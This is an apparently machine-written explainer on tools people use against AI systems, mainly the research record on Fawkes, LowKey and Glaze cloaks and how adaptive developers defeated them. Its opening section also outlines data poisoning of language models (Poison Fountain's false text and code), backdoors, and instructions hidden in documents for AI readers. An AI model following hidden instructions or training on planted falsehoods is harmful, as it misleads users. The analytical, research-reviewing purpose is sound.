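# Tools ordinary people use to resist or degrade AI systems

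## What these tools do and whom they act against

AI systems depend on material that other people made, such as photographs, drawings, web pages, reviews and street footage. Over roughly the past decade, researchers and hobbyists have published tools that let individuals interfere with that supply, or with the finished systems, without institutional backing. Some tools alter pictures before their owners post them. Fawkes alters portraits, Glaze and Nightshade alter artworks, and PhotoGuard alters images to protect them against AI editing. Printed patterns and disguises hinder surveillance cameras. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap the programs that copy websites, and Poison Fountain feeds those programs faulty text and code. Some authors hide instructions for AI systems in documents. The simplest method, which needs no software, is for a group of users to stop supplying data or to supply false data.

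Many people have tried at least one of these tools. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 Reddit communities, reports that Nightshade had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release, and that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI companies from copying their sites. But a download count isn't evidence that a tool works. Judging that requires knowing what happens to a page or picture after its owner posts it.

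### From a blog to a trained model

Suppose a woman keeps a blog about sailing. One page has a few hundred words about a harbour and a photograph of her on deck. The page's code also includes alt text, a short description of the photograph for readers who can't see it.

The first step is to collect web pages with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically and copies their content. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Many developers also use Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month, according to *LAION-5B* (2022), a paper describing a large public collection of captioned pictures.

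Filtering comes next and removes a great deal. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a typical process for text, in which software extracts the main text from each page, applies basic rules, deletes near-duplicates and then applies stricter quality rules. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a collection that started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl. Deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion before the main quality selection began. In their Reddit study, Zhang and colleagues also ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through three public filtering pipelines. C4, the most lenient, kept 15.3% of them, FineWeb 8.7% and DCLM-baseline 0.2%. Only 28.1% of those pages were in English, so an English sailing blog has a better chance of being kept, perhaps one in two under C4 and one in three under FineWeb.

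The photograph goes through a different process. In the *LAION-5B* procedure, software finds pictures with alt text, downloads them, and discards any with alt text shorter than five characters or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes. A model called CLIP then converts each picture and its description into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The software removes English pairs that score below 0.28. This step will probably remove the sailor's photograph if its alt text is "IMG_2041" but keep it if the text is "woman at the helm of a small yacht". The pool held 50 billion pairs before the CLIP step, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), and the finished set has 5.85 billion, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

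In training, the developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts the collected material well. After a company has trained an image generator on billions of pictures, someone else can train it a little further on a handful more so that it reproduces one artist's style or one person's face. This is usually called personalisation.

Use is everything that happens afterwards, and the sailor's material can become an input again here. A chatbot fetches her page to answer a question about moorings. A face recognition service, which matches a face to a known identity, compares her photograph with its files. A stranger loads the photograph into an AI image editor. A camera on the quay films her, and a person detector, which finds people in footage without identifying them, draws a box around her.

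| Stage | What happens | Tools that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler copies the page or picture | Blocking rules; tarpits, which serve a crawler endless slow pages of worthless text; withheld data |
| Filtering | Software discards copies, spam and low-scoring material | Few tools aim at this stage, but planted text and pictures have to get through it |
| Training | A developer fits a model to what is left | Cloaked artworks, poisoned pictures, false text |
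| Use | The finished model processes a new input | Patterned clothing, cloaks against AI editing, hidden instructions |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards agency NIST, divides attacks mainly by whether they happen during training or deployment. In data poisoning, which happens during training, someone places altered or false material where a developer will train on it, so that the model behaves worse or differently. At deployment the model is already finished, so a person can only alter what it receives. One example is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text inside a document as an instruction, though its user did not give it. A backdoor needs both stages, because someone plants a behaviour through the training data and a chosen trigger later sets it off.

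The practical difference is mostly timing. A training-time tool has to be applied before a crawler collects the work, and its user may never learn whether it had any effect. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* points out that cloaking a picture is too late once it is in a training set. A run-time tool acts at once, but it has to work against whichever version of the model is running at the time. Face recognition falls between the two, because a service may add a new photograph to its index without retraining anything.

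### A change of at most 8

Most picture tools rely on a perturbation, a small change that a program calculates so that a model misreads the image while people barely notice. Cloaking means adding a perturbation to one's own image before sharing it, to stop a model from using it as intended.

The size limit is usually written ε. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the program raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. These changes are small, but an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 such values, and the program can choose a direction for each one. Random noise of this size usually has little effect on a model, so the program works out which direction for each value moves the model's output towards the wrong answer. It changes the values by a small step, cuts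 any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit, and repeats the process.

This kind of limit caps the largest single change. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use other measures, such as the number of values changed or the overall size of the changes. None of these measures exactly matches what people can see. MediaNama (2024) reported that Nightshade's developers warned that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The illustrator Mignon Zakuga, who uses both Glaze and Nightshade, told Scientific American that the visible traces were a "necessary sacrifice".

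Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of methods for protecting pictures, reduce the whole task to two conditions. Write x for the original picture and x̃ for the protected one, d for the distance between them, F for the unwanted AI system, y for the output its operator is after, and g for whatever the operator does to the picture beforehand. The owner needs

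d(x, x̃) ≤ ε  and  F(g(x̃)) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the picture worth looking at. The second is harder to meet because the owner controls only x̃ and usually doesn't know F or g.

### The unknown model and the adaptive developer

Tool builders can rarely inspect F, the system that will process the picture, so they design against a substitute called a surrogate model. They then hope for good transfer, the degree to which a change designed against one model also works on another. Transfer does happen, and Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained models have overlapping boundaries between categories. How well it works depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Many builders use several surrogates at once to improve their chances. Beating the surrogate is not enough, though, because a face cloak has to defeat the commercial service that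 is actually running, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey.

Text tools mostly avoid this problem. A false statement about a programming library is false no matter which model trains on it, and an endless maze of pages can waste any crawler's time.

Part of g is unintentional. Platforms compress and resize uploads, which alone can wear away a perturbation. An adaptive developer, one who knows of a tool and changes data, model or pipeline in response, can do far more to defeat it. They can retrain, switch to another model, or use purification, which means processing an image to remove a protective perturbation before use. The owner cannot respond, because the picture is already public. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that the defender gets only one chance. They report getting past protections in eight case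 studies covering six schemes, using general-purpose image models that nobody had adapted to the task. More capable models did better, so existing protections may become less effective as models improve.

People attacking AI models have also benefited from moving second. When researchers published defences against adversarial images, people who knew how the defences worked broke them. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers got around ten detection methods in one study and thirteen defences in another. That history is part of the reason Zhang and colleagues, in their survey, expect protective perturbations to remain useful, since a decade of new model designs has not removed the underlying weakness. They may well be right about new perturbations calculated against new models, but these do little to help someone whose photograph went online in 2023 with a perturbation from that year.

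### Four aims

People use these tools for different reasons, and disputes about whether a tool "works" often mix the reasons up.

Many users simply want their own data left alone. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, expresses that aim clearly in its title and also mentions fan fiction writers who took their public stories down.

Nightshade's developers say they have a different aim. In a statement that MediaNama quoted, they said their goal was "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. A 2024 Marketplace interview about the tool described the same goal. The reasoning is that companies will pay for licences if cleaning scraped pictures costs enough. Ben Zhao, one of the two professors behind Nightshade, said on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that it was meant to give copyright "a little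 bit of teeth".

Making a model worse for everyone goes further. A service that plants false text for language models to train on is meant to make them less reliable, and if it succeeds, it also harms users who had no part in the dispute. Some people would accept that harm to put pressure on an AI company. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts harming a company's technology, or merely threatening to, among the ways the public can influence the company.

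Finally, visible protest depends on being noticed. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a technology company's products as a protest, and 30% were already doing so.

A tool can fail at one aim and succeed at another. If a filter discards a page of deliberate nonsense, the page fails as sabotage but succeeds if its author only wanted to stay out of the training set. If a company purifies every picture it collects, the cloaks no longer protect anyone, but the company has an extra processing bill, though possibly a small one. Vincent and colleagues cite research on people who quit the dating app Grindr, most of whom deleted the app from their phones without trying to close their accounts or erase the data the company held on them. Leaving may have made a point, and it withheld future data, but the company kept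 the data it already had.

Some aims also conflict, because poisoned data has no effect unless a crawler collects it, and avoidance works best when the crawler never visits.

### Builders, users and opponents

University laboratories build most of the picture tools. According to Scientific American, artists began writing to Zhao and his colleague Heather Zheng in 2022 to ask whether Fawkes, which the two had already made, could protect a drawing style. It couldn't, so they started work on Glaze and Nightshade. Web tools come more often from hobbyists, sometimes working alone. Poison Fountain's developer wrote 53.6% of the 291 posts on its Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues could attribute to an author.

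Individuals then run the tools, which can be slow. Zakuga said that cloaking a single image can take hours. It is hard to say how many people do this. In their Reddit study, Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts, out of 931,640, that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. In the communities devoted to the fight over AI, 55.8% of these posts concerned crawling or training data, and mainly involved cloaked pictures. But only 57 of 465 threads about nine tools included a claim that somebody had used one. The search relied largely on tool names, so it missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as quietly opting out.

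The opponents differ even more than the users do. A lone imitator may want to personalise an image generator on twenty drawings by one artist, and may have only cloaked copies. A leading AI company has billions of pictures, of which one artist's whole output is a negligible share, and engineers who can write a new filter. A firm that supplies face recognition to the police may hold photographs of a person from years before that person cloaked anything. A result against one of these opponents is weak evidence about the others. The lone imitator is also a greater threat than he used to be, since the method that Pleimling and colleagues tested takes almost no skill.

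It helps to ask three questions about any claim about such a tool: what the researchers measured, which opponent they tested it against, and what happened after the opponent adapted. They might have measured a drop in a face-matching score, artists' judgments of imitations, or the number of pages a crawler fetched. These are very different kinds of evidence, and none of them shows that a company changed its behaviour. The opponent might have been a laboratory surrogate, a commercial service, or a person with a motive.

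Researchers have tested the last question least. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that most protections have been tested mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. Of the fifteen methods they review that protect pictures from image generators, they class eleven as non-adaptive, two as resistant to ordinary image transformations and two as resistant to purification. They record a test on systems or people outside the developers' control for only two of the fifteen, Glaze and MetaCloak.

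## Cloaking photographs against face recognition (Fawkes)

Fawkes is a free program that cloaks portraits so that a face recognition service learns the wrong appearance for the person in them. A team at the University of Chicago released it in July 2020, about six months after the New York Times reported on Clearview AI, a private company that had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and used them to identify people without their consent. Unlike most such tools, Fawkes was soon studied by researchers who worked out how a prepared opponent could counter it.

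### How a cloak moves a face

A face recognition system compares faces as lists of numbers, not pixel by pixel. A component called a feature extractor turns each face into a list, and its developers train it so that two photographs of the same person get similar lists and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. The operator collects named photographs and stores their lists. To identify a new face, the system finds the stored list most similar to the new one. Some services also use the named photographs to train a classifier, which learns boundaries between different people's lists.

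Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a way to get a false position into those files. The program looks through a public collection of faces and, from a random handful of candidates, picks the person who looks least like the user to the extractor. For each of the user's photographs, it takes one picture of that stranger as a target and calculates a perturbation that moves the photograph towards it. Write x for the user's photograph, t for the target picture, Φ for the extractor and δ for the perturbation. The program searches for the δ that makes

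distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t))

as small as possible while the visible change stays under a fixed limit. Friends still see the user, but the extractor places the photograph near the stranger.

Suppose the extractor produced only two numbers for each photograph. Alice's ordinary photographs lie around (9, 1). Fawkes picks Tom, at (1, 9), as her target, and her cloaked photographs end up around (2, 8). A company collects only the cloaked ones and files Alice at (2, 8). It also has Bea on file, at (7, 3). Later a street camera films Alice, uncloaked, and the extractor puts her at (9, 2). That is 9.2 units from the position filed under her name and 2.2 from Bea's, so the system identifies her as Bea. Tom need not be in the company's files, but someone else on file must be closer to Alice's real position than her own filed position is. This is why cloaks protected only 68% of the time when a test system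 knew two people, and more than 99% of the time when it knew more than six.

Fawkes ran into two problems, which the same example illustrates. First, if the company finds a single uncloaked picture of Alice at (9, 1), the street photograph is only 1 unit away from it, and the system identifies her. Second, a different extractor might place her cloaked picture at (8, 2), close to its original position, which is also closer to the street photograph than Bea is.

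### The claims of 2020

Shan and colleagues counted a success whenever the system failed to identify the user in a new, uncloaked photograph. Their main claim was that cloaking succeeded more than 95% of the time, however the tracker trained its model. When Fawkes and the tracker used the same extractor, the success rate was 100%. Cloaks were much less effective when the extractors differed, so the team calculated them on extractors first trained to withstand small perturbations. These "robust" cloaks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time in every combination the team tried.

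The paper's abstract also claims over 80% protection when some uncloaked pictures leak to the tracker, but that figure depends on a second account. The user filled this account with pictures of somebody else, perturbed to lie near the user's real position and draw the match away from the user's name. Without the second account, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's pictures were uncloaked. The experiment assumed that the user knew which extractor the tracker had. When the decoys had to work against four possible extractors, average protection stayed above 65% as long as less than 31% of the pictures were uncloaked.

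The commercial tests covered Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++. The team uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to each service, then tested whether it could identify that person in 32 uncloaked ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented identification every time on Azure, 34% of the time on Amazon and never on Face++. Robust cloaks prevented it every time on all three, but the tests used only one person's face. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the system was future-proof.

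### Azure changes and a rival appears

The protection against Azure lasted about six months at most. In January 2021, Janssen and Carton repeated the Azure test with 101 photographs of one of themselves (*An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, 2021). They cloaked 70 with the then-current version of Fawkes, uploaded them along with pictures of 40 other people, and tested Azure on the remaining 31. Azure identified the right person in all 31, whatever the strength of the cloak. The cloaks did lower its average confidence, from 96.6% without cloaks to 79.3% with the strongest ones.

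On 28 January the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had made a significant change to Azure, which seemed to have been "trained to lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in circulation (quoted in Janssen and Carton). MIT Technology Review's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (2021) left the cause open and reported that an updated Fawkes worked against Azure again. That update, version 1.0, came out in April 2021.

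Meanwhile, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) had introduced a competing tool, *LowKey*. They argued that the Fawkes team had tested commercial services on far too few pictures and had counted only the system's first guess, when police often work from a list of candidates. LowKey pushes a photograph away from its owner's real position on four extractors at once, without aiming at any particular stranger. It also accounts for how the extractors will process the picture after blurring. The LowKey team cloaked the pictures of 100 people in a collection of 530, and added a large number of unrelated faces for the Amazon test. The table shows the share of new photographs that each service identified correctly.

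| Pictures on file | Amazon, first guess | Amazon, within 50 guesses | Azure, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

On these figures, Fawkes gave almost no protection against an investigator willing to look through 50 faces, while LowKey worked nearly perfectly. LowKey's developers produced the figures themselves, and the Fawkes team had reported results that looked just as good a year earlier.

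### Why the person who posts first cannot respond

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that a better cloak would not solve the problem, because users must commit to a cloak before the developer of the face recognition system chooses how to respond.

1. Once a collector has copied a photograph, its owner can't change the cloak on it.
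2. The collector can keep the copy for years, and it stays useful because faces change slowly. A system trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can reliably recognise that person at 30.
3. The collector chooses a model afterwards, and may choose one that nobody had invented when the owner cloaked the picture.
4. A tool for ordinary people has to be public, so the collector can run it on other photographs and train a model on the results. The user never sees the collector's model and can't find out whether the cloak works.

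A cloak has to defeat every model the collector might use for as long as the face stays recognisable, while the collector needs only one model that copes with one old cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds, in which the user posts new pictures each time and the collector may train on everything gathered so far. They deny that it is an arms race, as such contests are often called. If the collector learns in round five to read the cloaks from round two, even a much better cloak in round six doesn't help the user, because the collector can ignore the new pictures and go on identifying the user from the old ones.

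The first two premises are hard to dispute. The others depend on whether newer models resist old cloaks and whether training a model against a public tool works on people the collector hasn't seen before. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person had cloaked every picture available to the collector and nobody else had cloaked any. The researchers averaged the results over 20 different people.

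To test whether training could defeat the tool, the researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 265 of the celebrities and taught an older extractor to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar positions. Before this training, the system misidentified people who had cloaked their pictures 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards it identified them as easily as anyone else, although none of them was among the 265. A separate detector caught 99.8% of pictures that had been cloaked at full strength. A collector could use such a detector to keep only uncloaked pictures, and the police could use one to single out people who are trying to hide.

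Waiting for newer extractors worked as well, and took less effort. The original Fawkes, version 0.3, substantially raised the error rate on only one extractor, the one its developers had designed it against. It is therefore quite plausible that Microsoft changed its Azure model for reasons unrelated to Fawkes. Version 1.0 caused errors 100% of the time on the extractor it was designed against and worked against several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published in March 2021, before version 1.0 came out in April.

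LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to recognize faces. That system's error rate was 8% on ordinary photographs and 16% for people who used LowKey. OpenAI had released CLIP in January 2021, the same month LowKey came out.

Updating the tool doesn't protect pictures that are already in circulation. Version 1.0 had completely fooled the extractor, but when a person had cloaked half their pictures with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the same extractor made errors only 6% of the time. By then people had downloaded the earlier version half a million times.

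The same pattern appears with pictures of everyday objects. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed such pictures to fool four models that were current in 2015. The correct label had been among those models' top five guesses 93% of the time, and the perturbations reduced that to zero. On the same perturbed pictures, the figure was 36% for a model from the end of 2015 and 86% for one from 2020. The 2020 model was not designed to resist these particular perturbations.

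If a resistant model is less accurate on ordinary photographs, a collector can run the most accurate model first and use the resistant one only when the first model's confidence is low. In the experiments, this kept accuracy at least as high as before, and fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs had to go through both models.

The experiments have weaknesses. The photographs were tidy and already cropped to the face, only one person cloaked at a time, and nobody was known to be running a face recognition service built on CLIP. The claim that no cloak of this kind can ever work is a forecast based on two tools and seven extractors, but it is a fairly safe one, because the collector has to succeed only once, at any time in the future. The forecast doesn't cover disguises worn in front of a camera, because the wearer can change them after the operator has chosen a model.

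### The replies

The Fawkes team answered an early form of this criticism in 2020. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that it was too late for a tool like Fawkes because his company already held billions of pictures, and that Clearview could use Fawkes to improve its own model. In the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao replied that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt the model, because the company wouldn't know which ones were cloaked. He added that a user's cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber the old ones.

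Ton-That was right that a model can be trained to recognize people in cloaked pictures. A collector that runs the tool on its own pictures knows which ones are cloaked and can train a model on them. The model can then also recognize people in cloaked pictures who weren't in its training data. Posting enough cloaked pictures to outnumber the old uncloaked ones doesn't help much either. A system that looks for the nearest match needs only one good picture, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph greatly reduced protection. A collector could also use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out, which most adults who use social media probably have.

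A more modest defence of cloaks is that they delay recognition. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes obfuscation in general as a means to evade, obstruct or delay that need not protect anyone permanently. A few months of protection could matter to somebody who is hiding from a violent former partner and about to move house. But the user can't tell whether the cloak works or when it stops working. And if the operator keeps its camera footage, it can later use a better model to search the footage from those months.

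The University of Chicago team also expected cloaks to make face recognition more expensive to run without consent. The extra cost looks small, since training an existing extractor to resist the tools took pictures of 265 people and a short additional run. A company that switches to a newer model for better accuracy may also gain resistance to old cloaks at no extra cost. It could also cheaply remove the cloaks with a general image model, as Pleimling and colleagues did with several kinds of protection.

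The remaining case is the careless collector, who downloads a free model and never updates it. Cloaks do have some effect here, since version 1.0 and LowKey both worked against several older extractors in the 2021 experiments. Lagogiannis and colleagues got less encouraging results when they checked whether three open models from 2015 to 2018 still matched a photograph to its own cloaked copy. With Fawkes at its strongest setting, the models did so 86%, nearly 100% and 52% of the time. With LowKey, the figures were 97%, 97% and 47%. This is the hardest case for a cloak, because the collector already has the same picture uncloaked. LowKey did better when the two photographs were different, and it outperformed Fawkes there. These results don't show how either tool would do against a commercial service in 2026.

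Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that cloaks can do harm, because cautious people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline may post them if they trust the tool. They conclude that only legislation can help. Emily Wenger, who co-led the Fawkes project, thinks the law will always lag behind what people want, and UChicago CS, the computer science department's news site, quotes her as saying that tools like Fawkes "fill that gap". She may be right about the law, but a tool can fill the gap only if it works, and an old cloak now works mostly when the collector hasn't made the effort to defeat it.

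### Fawkes in 2026

Fawkes is still available for Windows, Mac and Linux, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). It has no phone version, and the team last updated it in May 2022, by which time it had been downloaded more than 840,000 times. BGR suggests that users test it by uploading a cloaked photograph and the original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. That would give the chatbot's owner the uncloaked picture, and the answer would be weak evidence of how well Fawkes works against a dedicated face recognition service.

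Lagogiannis and colleagues report that few people use such tools regularly, partly because of how the pictures look. Janssen and Carton noticed blue spots on strongly cloaked faces that could be mistaken for bruises. Lagogiannis and colleagues therefore built cloaks into filters like those people already use on Instagram. In their study, 630 participants found a black-and-white filter the most acceptable cloak, even though it changed the picture most. A version of that filter designed against two face recognition models cut matches to 10% or less on all three models tested. But the participants had rated a version designed against only one model, and one of the other two models still matched 99.6% of that version's pictures.

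## Cloaking artworks against style imitation (Glaze)

Glaze is a free program that cloaks pictures of artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. The University of Chicago laboratory that made Fawkes released it in March 2023. By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and its companion Nightshade a combined total of almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Glaze mainly defends against individuals who want new pictures in a living artist's style without hiring the artist.

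### How an imitator copies a style

Anyone can get a picture in the style of Van Gogh by asking an image generator for one, because the model was trained on many of his paintings labelled with his name. This rarely works for an illustrator with a modest following, so an imitator trains the generator further on the illustrator's own pictures. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) describes how someone did this with a small set of works by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and publicly shared the resulting images without crediting her.

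Generators such as Stable Diffusion, a free model that most imitators used at the time, have an encoder that compresses each picture into a list of numbers. During training, a program adds random noise to the list, and the model tries to predict the noise with the help of a caption. The training error is

‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise that the program added, z is the noisy list, t is the noise level, c is the caption and ε_θ is the model's prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to make this error small. To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text. A decoder then turns the finished list back into a picture.

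Personalisation continues the model's training on one artist's pictures. The imitator adds the artist's name to every caption, and the model learns to associate the name with whatever the pictures have in common, which is mostly their style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. DreamBooth retrains the model itself, but other methods change less. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and Textual Inversion only adds a new word to the model's vocabulary.

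### Moving the style and leaving the harbour

Fawkes couldn't protect a drawing style because image generators record more about a picture than face recognition systems do. A face recognition system keeps little besides identity, so a perturbation can be designed to change only that. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from a list of numbers, so those numbers also record objects, positions and colours. A Fawkes-style cloak alters all of these at once, using up the limited visible change it is allowed on features unrelated to style.

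Nobody has a formula for style, so Glaze gets at it through a comparison. Suppose an artist paints a harbour in pale watercolour.

1. Glaze compares the artist's work with a collection of other styles and picks one at random from those that are moderately far away, between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. Say it picks Van Gogh.
2. An image model repaints the harbour in Van Gogh's manner, with the same boats in the same places.
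3. Glaze calculates a perturbation that makes the encoder's list for the original watercolour resemble the list for the repainted version.

Because the two pictures show the same harbour, the lists differ mainly in style, and the perturbation works mainly on that. Write x for the artwork, T for the target style, Ω(x, T) for the repainted version, Φ for the encoder and δ for the perturbation. Glaze looks for the δ that makes

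distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)))

as small as possible, subject to |δ| < p.

The limit p differs from the cap of 8 per pixel value described earlier. Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, a score from a neural network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. In practice the program minimises a sum:

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0).

With p at 0.05, a perturbation that scores 0.04 adds no penalty. One that scores 0.07 adds a penalty of 0.02 times α, so the program shifts the style less to bring the score back down. The artist then posts the result. If an imitator trains a model on enough of these pictures, the model learns a style between watercolour and Van Gogh's.

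Shan and colleagues argued that Glaze should hold up better than Fawkes did. A face recognition system outputs a name, which is often still correct when a cloak has been weakened. An image generator's output isn't all-or-nothing, so even a small remaining shift changes the picture, and a mixture of two styles is no use to someone who wants a convincing imitation.

### What the artists said in 2023

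The Glaze team asked artists to judge the tool because software is poor at judging style. The main survey had 1,156 participants from the art community, 151 of whom also took a longer follow-up. The team adapted image generators to imitate historical painters and four current artists, who supplied unpublished pieces. Participants saw four of an artist's real works next to four imitations and rated, on a five-point scale, how well Glaze had protected the artist. The top two ratings counted as success.

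Without Glaze, about 4% to 5% of ratings for imitations made with Stable Diffusion counted as successful protection. With Glaze, the rate was 94.3% for the current artists and 93.3% for the historical ones, which is the basis of the paper's headline claim of more than 92%. The rate stayed above 90% when the imitator used a different encoder from Glaze's, and it was 87.2% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures. Protection also succeeded more than 92% of the time against scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service.

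The protection success rate stayed above 85% against countermeasures. The team altered the cloaked pictures before training and repaired the results afterwards. It also trained the model on cloaked examples, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with faces. But participants counted protection as successful whenever the imitation was poor, whatever the cause, and several of these countermeasures badly damaged the pictures by themselves. The rate therefore partly reflects clumsy countermeasures, and a more careful imitator might do much better.

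### A more careful imitator

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) took the role of someone trying to imitate artists' styles despite cloaking. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the critique of Fawkes. They tested Glaze 1.1.1, a similar tool called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which was built to stop people from generating fake pictures of a person. The tests covered five historical and five contemporary artists, and assumed that the imitator had 18 pictures from each artist, all cloaked.

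They then processed the pictures in four different ways before or during training. Three of the methods needed only general image tools that predated the protections. The most effective method has an image model redraw much of the fine detail, which removes the perturbation.

Each pair in the user study had one picture from a generator trained on an artist's cloaked art and one from a generator trained on the same artist's uncloaked art. Five paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the better picture, in separate rounds for quality and for style. With ten subjects per artist, each combination of artist, tool and method received 50 votes. If 20 votes favour the pictures from cloaked art, the imitator's success rate is 40%. A rate of 50% means raters couldn't tell the difference and the cloak had no effect, while a perfect cloak would push the rate towards zero.

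The table gives the average rates for style.

| Tool | No attempt at removal | Best single method | Best of four methods for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 30.8% | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| Mist | 19.4% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8% | 44.0% | 52.4% |

The last column slightly overstates the imitator's success, because raters picked the best of four attempts made from cloaked pictures, while the uncloaked side had only one. The middle column is a fairer comparison. There, raters still preferred the imitation made from cloaked pictures about two times in five, so the cloaks hindered the imitator only a little. That offers little comfort to an artist who hoped to deter imitators.

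The most damaging figure for Glaze may be the one measured without any attempt to remove the cloak. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10% on their scale. They got about three times that just by switching from the Glaze team's training program to a popular one, and artists can't control which program an imitator uses. The Glaze team's program, once shared, made worse imitations even from uncloaked art, possibly because it ran an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper had reported.

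The study's raters were ordinary people, because most of the artists whom the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Some raters may have missed differences that a painter would see. The researchers reply that ordinary people buy art too, which is reasonable for commissions but less so for jobs at film studios. The study also covered only ten artists, and the results varied a lot among them. With the best single method, the imitator's success rate on quality against Glaze was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for both Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper.

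### The Glaze team's reply

The researchers warned the Glaze Project, the Chicago team behind Glaze, before publishing. The team replied, confirming that the strongest method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method removes the artist's detail along with the cloak, and that the damage is worst on faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. The team had first tested its own version of the method, but after the researchers shared their code, it acknowledged that the researchers' version produced better pictures.

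The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist the method. Hönig and colleagues had already run a small test of version 2.0 on one artist who draws in a cartoon style, and found more visible marks and no better protection. They accept that 2.1 targets their methods but point out that it doesn't protect art already posted with earlier versions.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether a breakable tool is worth having. The Glaze Project compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful but imperfect, and says artists will update the program and cloak their pictures again as needed. An updated virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but a new cloak does not change copies people have already saved, which is also true of Fawkes.

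### Some pictures are much harder to protect

Averages over artists don't tell someone about to post a picture how well that particular picture will be protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection varies from one artwork to the next, and built a program called PATINA to predict it. They protected each of 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, with six methods at nine strengths from 2/255 to 18/255, for 54 combinations per artwork. Glaze wasn't among the six methods, but Tang and colleagues' StyleProtect was.

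For each combination, the researchers personalised Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the single protected artwork, generated 20 pictures and measured how closely their style matched the original. They turned this into a protection score:

s = (S_o − S_p) / (S_o − S_b).

S_o is the similarity when the imitator trains on the unprotected artwork, S_p is the similarity when the imitator trains on the protected one, and S_b is the similarity when the generator has had no extra training. Suppose these are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.30. Training on the unprotected artwork raises similarity by 0.40, and the cloak removes 0.16 of that gain, so the score is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. A score of 0 means the cloak had no effect, and 1 means it removed the entire gain from training.

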